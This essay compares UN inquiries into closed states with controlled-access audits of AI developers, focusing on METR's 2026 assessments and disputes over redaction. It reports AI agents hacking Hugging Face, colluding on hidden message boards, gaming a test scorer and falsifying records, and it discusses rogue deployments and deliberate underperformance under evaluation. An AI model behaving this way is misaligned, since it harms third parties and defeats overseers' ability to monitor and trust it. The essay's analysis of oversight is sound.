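# Assessing AI developers that control auditor access: what fact-finding without entry can teach

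## Investigating places that refuse entry, and AI developers that limit access

Fact-finding without entry means establishing what happens in a place whose authorities refuse investigators access. United Nations commissions, arms inspectors, human rights organisations and scholars have for decades investigated states that close their borders to outsiders or admit them only for guided visits. They interview people who have left, study satellite photographs and compare official documents. They also try to estimate how far the evidence they obtain differs from the evidence they miss.

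Outsiders face a milder version of the same difficulty with AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These developers let some auditors in, but they usually choose the auditors and what those auditors see, and often decide what they may publish. Access is called controlled access when the party under examination sets the scope, timing or material, or controls publication.

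In both settings, the party under examination holds the evidence and benefits from a favorable report. A government that runs secret prisons knows where they are. A developer that tells customers its model is safe has the test results and the record of who chose the tests, and it wants to sell the model. An outsider who relies on what such a party offers can describe every item accurately and still be misled, because the party chose the items. Omissions on a guided visit are harder to notice than a refusal of entry.

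Governments have nonetheless started to rely on outside audits of AI. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large developers to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement takes effect only on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). In December 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Those pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. For at least another year, then, an outside auditor's access to an American developer will mostly depend on the developer's consent.

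### Commissions of inquiry

A UN commission of inquiry is a temporary, non-judicial body that investigates alleged violations of human rights law, the laws of war or international criminal law, and recommends what to do about them. Some are called "fact-finding missions" instead, with little difference in substance. The Human Rights Council, the Security Council, the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the High Commissioner for Human Rights have all created such bodies. Countries investigated by these bodies include North Korea, Syria and Myanmar. The High Commissioner's office (OHCHR) had supported or fielded close to 50 of them by 2015, when it published *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, its guide to how they should work.

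Under its standard terms, a UN commission of inquiry asks for freedom of movement throughout the country, unhindered access to all places and establishments, free access to documents and physical evidence, and a promise that nobody who talks to the commission will suffer for it. Harwood (2018) explains in *Navigating between principle and pragmatism*, a legal thesis on more than thirty UN inquiries into atrocities, that commissions generally cannot compel anyone to produce documents or appear as a witness, and cannot enter a territory without the state's consent. The exception is an inquiry that the Security Council creates under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, because member states must carry out the Council's decisions. Other commissions depend on requests like the one in the Human Rights Council's 2013 resolution on North Korea, which "urged" the government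 to allow unrestricted access. Commissions' reports also have no direct legal effect.

Such a body can still gather information that others use, as one did on Myanmar. In 2017 the Human Rights Council set up a mission to investigate alleged abuses by Myanmar's security forces, especially in Rakhine State, home of the Rohingya minority. Myanmar opposed the decision and barred the commissioners. In March 2018 they told the Council that information from outside the country pointed to violations "of the most serious kind". The Council renewed the mandate. A month later, Harwood recounts, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court cited the mission's statement when asking whether the court had jurisdiction over the alleged deportation of the Rohingya to Bangladesh.

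Myanmar's refusal was not unusual. PIAC, an Australian legal centre that has investigated events in Sri Lanka from abroad, reports that in recent years states denied or significantly restricted access for over two-thirds of the commissions and missions that OHCHR supported.

According to OHCHR, investigators without entry in several of these cases, including the 2009 mission on Gaza and the 2011 mission on Syria, travelled to neighbouring countries to meet people with first-hand knowledge. They also invited witnesses to testify abroad, relied more on official statements and public material, and used informal contacts who could relay the authorities' position. The witnesses they can reach this way are refugees, asylum seekers and foreign professionals such as journalists, and investigators increasingly interview them by video or audio link. The North Korea commission, for instance, drew heavily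 on interviews with people who had left the country.

Investigators who work from outside depend heavily on corroboration. OHCHR advises them to aim for two other independent and reliable sources for any piece of information, though one may be enough if the original source is reliable and first-hand. The investigator's own observation can count as that one source, for example when they see scars that match an account of torture. When there is no second source, as with abuse in a cell that nobody else saw, investigators compare the details with what they already know about the place, the alleged perpetrators and their methods, and look for the same pattern in other incidents. This is weaker than a second witness, because accounts that circulate within one refugee community can come to resemble each other. A commission must also choose and explain its standard of proof, which is how certain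 it needs to be before it states a finding.

OHCHR itself says that lack of cooperation has not stopped commissions from reaching conclusions. That is true, but a commission can reach a conclusion and be wrong. The best test of these methods comes from places that later let investigators in.

### What an AI audit examines

Here, an auditor is any outside person or body, paid or unpaid, that examines a developer or its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into evaluation, which measures properties of a model or company, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true.

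Much of an audit concerns the model itself. Auditors test its abilities, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack, and its tendencies, such as whether it deceives users. A model may be able to do something that it rarely does, so abilities and tendencies need different tests. Auditors also examine the developer's safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or defences against theft of the model. And they check the developer's claims that it ran safety tests as described or followed its own rules before a release. None of this is easy, even when the developer cooperates. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

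What an auditor can find depends on the kind of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, which is roughly what a paying customer can do. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the model's internal numbers. These include its weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds, and its activations, which it computes while processing a particular input. Brundage and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include access to the training data. They also describe an intermediate gray-box level, where the auditor might see the model's written-out reasoning, the raw scores behind each choice of word, or samples of internal logs, but not the full weights.

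A developer can give auditors access to its documents and staff without giving them access to the model, or the other way round. The relevant documents are internal risk assessments, incident reports, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power. An auditor may have a model's weights without knowing whether the safety team objected to its release, or may have read the minutes of that argument without ever testing the model.

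Most outside evaluators have had neither. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had only black-box access. A few, including the independent evaluator METR, got better access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. UN commissioners are more independent, because a UN body sets up the inquiry and they take no instructions from governments. The state under examination does not pay them or decide whether to release the report. Harwood knew of only one UN inquiry report that remained confidential.

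To show what different amounts of access can support, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | What an audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
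| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; short-notice inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the lowest level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year and considered the top two not yet feasible. At both of the lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A commission investigating North Korea could hardly make that assumption. At the fourth level the auditor no longer makes it, and Brundage and colleagues compare this standard to one used for states, calling it "treaty-grade" after the verification of arms control agreements. Such explicit comparisons between the two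 fields are rare. OHCHR and Harwood do not discuss AI companies, so the parallels that follow are inferences from their work.

### Four questions for any method

A method that worked on a closed state worked under particular conditions, and those conditions may not hold for a developer. Four questions help to find out:

1. Do enough people or signals get out?
2. Does the trace reveal the fact in dispute?
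3. Can the developer fake or suppress it?
4. Can an investigator check it against something independent?

Investigators who cannot enter a place need enough people to have left it to give testimony. They could study Myanmar from Bangladesh because so many Rohingya had fled there. But if everyone who gets out comes from the same border province, investigators could learn a lot about that province from a thousand interviews and still learn little about the capital. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people or records observed differ from those not observed. At an AI developer, there may be nobody to interview at all, for example if only ten people know about a decision and none of them resigns.

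Traces can also be plentiful and accurate but concern the wrong thing. A satellite photograph may show that a building exists but not what happens inside. Brundage and colleagues describe a version of this problem in AI audits, which they call portfolio blindness. Developers keep many models and variants at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

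The party under investigation can also interfere with the inquiry. OHCHR lists intimidating witnesses and victims among the ways authorities obstruct an inquiry. A developer has milder methods, such as using confidentiality agreements and choosing which version of a model the auditor tests. How easily it can interfere depends on the evidence, since leaving a memo out of a folder is much easier than hiding a data centre from a satellite. Brundage and colleagues suggest countermeasures that include random sampling of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also want auditors to count a refusal of access against a company unless it has adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

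Finally, an investigator needs to triangulate, which means checking a claim against different kinds of sources that do not depend on each other. People often overlook the need for independence. Three former employees who all heard a story from the same colleague count as one source, as do a developer's published test score and the news reports that repeat it.

### How developers differ from closed states

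The most obvious difference is size, since a developer has thousands of staff and a state has millions of inhabitants. Staff can resign without having to escape across a border, so former employees should be much easier to find than North Korean refugees. But they are also much easier to identify as sources. OHCHR warns that the information in a report can itself reveal a confidential source. That risk is acute when the information comes from a meeting that only six people attended. Statistical corrections that work on samples of thousands of refugees may also be useless on a sample of nine former employees.

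A developer also sells its product to the public, so anyone with an account can question the model and publish the answers. Closed states offer nothing comparable. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers might use certain dangerous systems only internally, or offer selected customers versions with fewer guardrails. The public product also changes constantly, so a finding that was accurate at the time can mislead within days or weeks. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A prison camp, by contrast, can stay in place for decades, which gives investigators time to accumulate evidence.

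Unlike states, AI developers are subject to courts and legislatures, which may be the most important difference between the two cases. A UN commission lacks compulsory powers because it faces a sovereign state, but courts can order a company to produce documents. Harwood observes that inquiries under a country's own law may have coercive powers, depending on the legal system. Lawmakers have begun to use their authority over developers. Under California's 2025 law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the power to verify what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in detail. California has since created a register of AI auditors and barred anyone not on it from conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party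 audits*. OpenAI has endorsed a plan that would make independent reviews compulsory, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Where AI auditors lack the power to enter, it is largely because legislators have not given it to them, and they still could. Even then, outside methods would remain useful for checking whether the documents a developer hands over are complete.

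Some of a developer's secrets are legitimate. Stolen weights would let a thief run the model without its safeguards, and details of how someone might misuse a model to build a biological weapon could help an attacker. Privacy law restricts the sharing of some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material. States have legitimate secrets too, but there is no innocent reason to conceal torture. A developer's refusal to grant access is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a state's, and an auditor should be slower to draw an adverse inference from it. Still, the need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the material and how much they publish, but a poor reason to exclude every auditor. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" study a rival's confidential information while staying out of the decisions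 it could distort.

The remaining difference, which has no good precedent in human rights work, is that a model may recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems will be more likely to underperform on purpose, which would make their visible outputs a poorer guide to what they can do. This can happen without the developer arranging it or knowing about it. The nearest human parallel is perhaps a prisoner who answers questions while a guard is in the room. Investigators get around that by interviewing former prisoners abroad, where they can speak more freely, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a model. White-box access may help, since it lets an auditor look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's internal numbers, but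 most auditors do not have it.

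## What admitted auditors are shown and may publish

Besides posting a guard in the room, a host can control what visitors learn by staging what they see. On 23 June 1944 the SS received Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), at Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp for Jews in occupied Czechoslovakia. Two Danish officials came too, because Denmark had pressed for news of the several hundred Danish Jews in the camp. The SS had made prisoners paint the house fronts and plant gardens along the route. In May it had deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz to make the camp look less crowded. Rossel had no chance to talk to prisoners alone. He wrote a favourable report, calling Theresienstadt a final destination whose inmates did not normally go on to other camps. That autumn the SS deported more than 18,000 of them to Auschwitz.

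Much of what Rossel described was really there on the day he visited. But he wrongly assumed that the route he was shown was representative of the camp, and he accepted his hosts' word about deportations, which nobody can check by walking down a street. Decades later he complained to the film-maker Claude Lanzmann that no prisoner had given him any sign, but the prisoners knew that the SS would still be there after he left.

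Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was more careful about what she claimed after a restricted visit. In May 2022 she spent six days in China, partly in Xinjiang, where the government had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. She travelled inside a Covid-19 "closed loop", which left little room for chance encounters. At the end she said that the visit "was not an investigation" and that she could not assess the full scale of the detention centres. Three months later her office published a report that drew on documents, satellite images and interviews with people who had first-hand knowledge. It concluded that China's treatment of these minorities in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The visit seems to have contributed little to that conclusion.

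Five UN experts went further and turned down a visit to the American detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, which they had asked for years to see. In October 2005 the United States offered three of them a single day there, without private interviews with detainees. The experts declined in November. Their report, published the following February, relied on former detainees living in Europe, lawyers, public documents and the US government's written answers, and called for the camp to close. The government objected that the experts had rejected a first-hand look, and pointed out that the ICRC already visited the detainees. The ICRC could talk to detainees in private, but it gave its findings only to the government, as it usually does.

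The experts were insisting on the UN's standard terms for country visits, which resemble a commission of inquiry's terms but are more specific about conversations. The host government must allow confidential, unsupervised contact with witnesses, including prisoners. The usual promise that nobody will suffer for talking to the visitor covers officials as well as private citizens. Each term would have made the Theresienstadt deception harder. With freedom of movement, Rossel could have left the painted streets. In a private conversation, a prisoner might have told him about the May deportations, but only if the prisoner believed the promise of protection, and nobody at Theresienstadt had reason to believe the SS.

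### Evidence that the host chooses

Free movement and private interviews both stop the host from choosing the evidence. The effect of that choice is easy to underestimate, and a small calculation helps show it.

An auditor who wants to know how often a model misbehaves might read ten transcripts, which are records of what the model wrote and did in particular sessions. If 20% of all transcripts show misbehavior, the chance that ten random ones are all clean is about 11% (0.8^10), so a clean random set is decent evidence that the true rate is lower than 20%. But if the developer chooses the ten, it can supply clean ones as long as ten exist, and the auditor learns only that the model behaved well in those ten sessions.

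A better model than this one might misbehave in 1% of transcripts. Ten random transcripts from the better model would all be clean about 90% of the time, making it roughly 8.4 times as likely as the worse model to produce a clean random set. When the developer picks the transcripts, the set is always clean for both models, so the ratio falls to 1 and auditors cannot use the set to tell the models apart.

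The auditor may not know how the developer selected the transcripts. If the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone picked only clean ones, the ratio drops from 8.4 to about 4.6. At a 50% chance it is 1.7. Since even a fairly mild suspicion removes much of what the auditor could have learned from an honest developer's sample, an honest developer should want the auditor to draw the sample.

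Asking for more transcripts does not help if the developer still chooses them, and neither does drawing them at random if the developer controls the pool. Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts, and the 200 bad ones all come from one internal tool. If the company leaves that tool out, any random sample from the other 800 will be clean. This is the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues describe, and a developer can cause it without dishonest intent, for instance if an engineer exports the logs that are easiest to reach.

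When a developer selects the material, an auditor learns more from evidence of misconduct than from favorable evidence, because the developer could have left out anything damaging.

### Three METR assessments

METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, published three assessments in 2026 for which developers gave it unusual access. METR lives on donations, though AI companies also give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. The three assessments differed considerably in their terms:

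| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Hugging Face investigation (August) | Anthropic acceleration assessment (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Four companies' most capable internal models, with raw reasoning; non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; conversations with OpenAI staff | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews |
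| Staff and duration | One-month assessment window | Three people, six days on site | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks |
| Publication terms | Companies could redact non-public information or leave silently, but could not veto the report | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
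| Stated limits | Redactions; some unflattering claims withheld | Seven agreed questions; main model unavailable; gaps in the data | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

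METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what non-public information METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and had no right to approve it. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without the public knowing. Because of this "silent exit" option, readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the process and left when the findings looked bad. The option probably also gave the four that stayed some bargaining power, since METR wanted them to stay.

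METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design and its decisions during the pilot, including how hard it fought redactions. It avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Careful editors drop weak claims, but dropping only the unflattering ones would make the companies look better than the evidence supports. Readers have no way to tell how often METR dropped such claims.

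METR still stands by its conclusions, and its case is reasonable. It says that it flagged any redaction it thought highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that it had more editorial independence than in earlier engagements. Four companies also let it publish that their AI agents could plausibly escape their control on a small scale, a finding they probably would not have chosen to publicize. The pilot's terms give more reason to worry about what is missing from the report than to doubt that finding.

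### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation.

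The access made a difference in assessing the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the goal as stealing the test solutions, in a passage that draws on Hugging Face's forensic analysis. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Hugging Face could see what happened on its servers, but it would have had trouble establishing this motive from outside.

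The investigators could say little about other matters because OpenAI had agreed to only seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. Unfavourable answers on these matters would have reflected badly on OpenAI's management, whereas the seven agreed questions concerned its agents' behaviour. There may be an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was still investigating and three people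 could not have covered everything in six days. Either way, the independent account covered only the agents, and readers had to rely on OpenAI for information about the company's own conduct.

The evidence within scope had problems too. METR (2026) notes that the datasets did not capture all the activity related to the attack. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Greenblatt describes these entries as easy-to-notice tests and says that the investigators never saw an agent alter the original source of the transcripts. Guided prison visits do not have this complication. Even if a developer acts in good faith and gives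 an auditor everything it has, the model may have falsified some of the records.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes METR and Redwood's work as a third-party assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident". The description is accurate, but a quick reader could easily take it as an endorsement of OpenAI's whole account. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and "then taking full credit for having an independent investigation". The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

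The ICRC keeps its prison reports confidential, but if a government publishes selected parts, the ICRC reserves the right to publish the whole text. An AI auditor could ask for a similar right to publish a correction or the relevant passage, without asking first, whenever a developer cites the audit in public.

### What a redaction statement tells the reader

The longest of the three assessments had the most severe redactions. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They also guessed that AI accounted for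 perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The published evidence gives these conclusions only limited support. It centres on an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what else it saw, which included measurements from different stages of training, data on computing power and forecasts for a future model. Much of this is missing from the public version.

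METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has a redaction statement at the top of the page, a short notice in which an auditor discloses whether the developer removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

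Telling readers that evidence was removed is a real improvement on silence. METR's readers know that Anthropic removed evidence and roughly what kind, whereas Rossel's readers did not know that the SS had chosen the route. But METR's readers cannot judge whether METR read that evidence correctly. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to put it together. Because the evidence is ambiguous, a second reader might well reach another conclusion, but no outside reader can see it.

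Readers also can't easily tell which way to adjust for redactions. Mowshowitz takes them to imply that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but the public statement does not establish this. Redacted evidence can also be very informative by making an auditor more confident in a moderate estimate or by ruling out an extreme one. Auditors could help readers a lot by adding one sentence to these notices, stating whether the public evidence alone would have led them to a higher, lower or less certain conclusion. This would seldom reveal a trade secret.

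The threshold for mentioning a redaction also matters. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR flagged redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that companies removed a number of interesting details that fell below this threshold. The Hugging Face report similarly states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Both statements depend on the auditor's judgement of what is important. A developer that removes several minor details may change the impression a report gives, even if none of them is important on its own.

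A veto is worse than a redaction because people only hear about the reviews that the company lets through, so a published review cannot show how the company treats harsh ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely. To its credit, Anthropic did not, and it made no redactions. They had agreed to these terms before METR obtained better ones, and their review was light and relied solely on the company's internal report.

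There is better evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February risk report, which had argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said that the report did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. Publishing both let the public see the mistake and how it was corrected.

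### A public report and its private version

The August 2026 edition of the same risk report shows what an auditor can find by comparing the public and private texts. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

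Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence is consistent with Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97, which is below 2. But it omits the uncertainty, so someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was comfortably below the line, when the company itself considered it plausible that it was over. This distortion is mild and may have been unintentional, but it would have been practically impossible to detect from outside, because the public text contains no false number to refute.

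The difference affected how people judged Anthropic's compliance with its own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

An auditor who sees only the text intended for publication cannot compare it with the private version. Anthropic had allowed a similar comparison before, when it shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is one of the most useful kinds of access and one of the easiest to provide, since the developer has already written both texts. It is limited because the developer writes even the private version for a reviewer. METR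 said the practices used in the 2025 exercise would not withstand a developer who was trying to game the review.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026), cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

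The talks concerned embedded evaluators, auditors who work temporarily inside a developer's offices or systems. The companies feared that these evaluators would take secrets to a competitor. One source told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third source, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that their most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

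Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access much like that of its own employees. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (Akinai, 2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

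"No veto" falls short of full editorial independence. Three weeks later, METR published the acceleration assessment with most of its best evidence missing. Anthropic controlled most of what a reader would need to check the verdict, though not the verdict itself. The public statements in September were about findings, so the companies can honour them to the letter while removing the evidence behind the findings.

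Developers have a serious argument for limiting what auditors publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to show evaluators a great deal in private and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The acceleration assessment was especially sensitive because METR was studying what made Anthropic's research faster, and a detailed account could make other companies' research faster too. METR quotes Anthropic's description of its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who worries about the pace of AI development might favour those redactions on safety grounds. But they also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider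 cannot tell which purpose decided a particular case.

The fear of leaks is reasonable as well, but evaluators can reduce the risk without giving up editorial control. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions address the fear of leaks, but not the disagreement over what belongs in the published report.

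*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She concedes that outside scientists will have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but says they should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Publication would also let people evaluate the evaluators. If an auditor published only an overall verdict, nobody could tell whether its investigation was competent or just friendly to the company.

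Financial auditors do not publish a client's ledgers, yet investors rely on their opinions, because accountants work to detailed common standards that give a short opinion a fairly definite meaning. A developer could cite this practice to defend keeping audit evidence private, but AI audits lack comparable standards. Cotra points out that the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage, and that companies' claims about it are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Until there are agreed methods, an auditor's statement that the risk is low mostly conveys the auditor's opinion. The case for keeping evidence private should get stronger as standards develop, but today it is weak for the questions on which developers most want secrecy.

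Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's safety work, but Anthropic redacted material so that competitors would not learn from it. She says companies learn from each other mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. The two positions are compatible if information about how a company monitors its models can be separated from information about how it builds them faster. That is often feasible for an assessment of monitoring but hardly feasible for an assessment of research speed, where a second confidential reader may be more realistic than publication. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain the full report.

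METR's current principles, published in October 2026 as *Our approach to working with AI companies*, allow developers to redact non-public information. In return, METR kept the right in the Anthropic assessment to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended significantly on them. These terms fall short of Cotra's ideal but are considerably better than those of the review that Anthropic could have vetoed.

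### Writing the UN's terms into a contract

The following comparison is an inference from the practices of METR and the UN, neither of which presents country visits as a model for AI audits. Most of the UN's terms for these visits have a workable equivalent in AI audits.

For an auditor, the equivalent of freedom of movement would be the right to choose what to examine. The developer would give the auditor a list of all its models, including those used only internally, and the auditor would draw random samples from complete logs. The contract could require a senior executive to sign the list, so that an omission would be a false statement rather than an oversight, though this would not guarantee that the list is complete. The parties could still exclude dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, as long as the report identifies the exclusion.

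Private interviews are apparently hard to obtain, even though they are easy to require on paper. If a company employee watches embedded evaluators while they work, staff cannot talk to them in confidence. Using company hardware may also compromise confidentiality, because an employer can usually see what people do on its machines. A developer worried about leaks could search the files evaluators take away instead of sitting in on interviews. To contact staff, evaluators would need a channel that the company cannot monitor.

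The promise of no reprisals may give more protection at a company than in most of the countries that UN experts visit, because an employee can sue over a broken contract, which nobody at Theresienstadt could do. To be useful, the promise has to release staff from their confidentiality agreements when they talk to the auditor. It also has to cover subtler penalties, such as a lost promotion, though it cannot stop managers from guessing who talked.

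UN experts write their own reports and the government can only comment, so the UN's terms need no clause about editorial control. An audit contract has to state explicitly that the auditor controls the report. It should deny the developer a veto, set a short deadline for the developer to request redactions, and let the auditor state the subject of each redaction and its effect on the conclusions. The parties should announce the audit when it begins, so that the public will notice if no report appears.

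Even a well-drafted contract leaves the developer free to hire another auditor next time. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR avoids financial dependence by refusing payment, but it still needs access, and the Frontier Risk Report shows that this need affected its decisions. One reader commented on METR's summary of that report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

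### When to say no

An auditor weighing an offer of access could imagine that the company has a serious problem of the kind under investigation, then ask what the published report would look like. If it would look the same for a company without the problem, readers cannot learn from it whether the problem exists. The ten hand-picked transcripts fail this test. The day trip to Guantánamo also failed it, because a detainee with a guard beside him would probably have said much the same whether or not guards had mistreated him.

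The Hugging Face investigation had enough access to answer its seven questions, but not to judge the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, which it did not claim to assess. An auditor can accept limited access if it can publish the limits and keeps its conclusions within them. It should probably decline the work if the developer will not let the terms be public, because readers will then assume that the auditor saw more than it did. Letting the developer veto unfavourable findings is almost as bad. Both restrictions are a different matter if the auditor is only advising the company in private, as the ICRC advises governments, but then neither side should present the result as an audit.

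After the experts declined to visit Guantánamo in 2005, no UN expert entered until 2023. They could still write a substantial report because enough former detainees were living in Europe and willing to talk. An AI auditor who declines may have no comparable outside sources, and the developer may hire a more accommodating firm. A refusal therefore puts more pressure on the developer if the leading evaluators insist on the same minimum terms.

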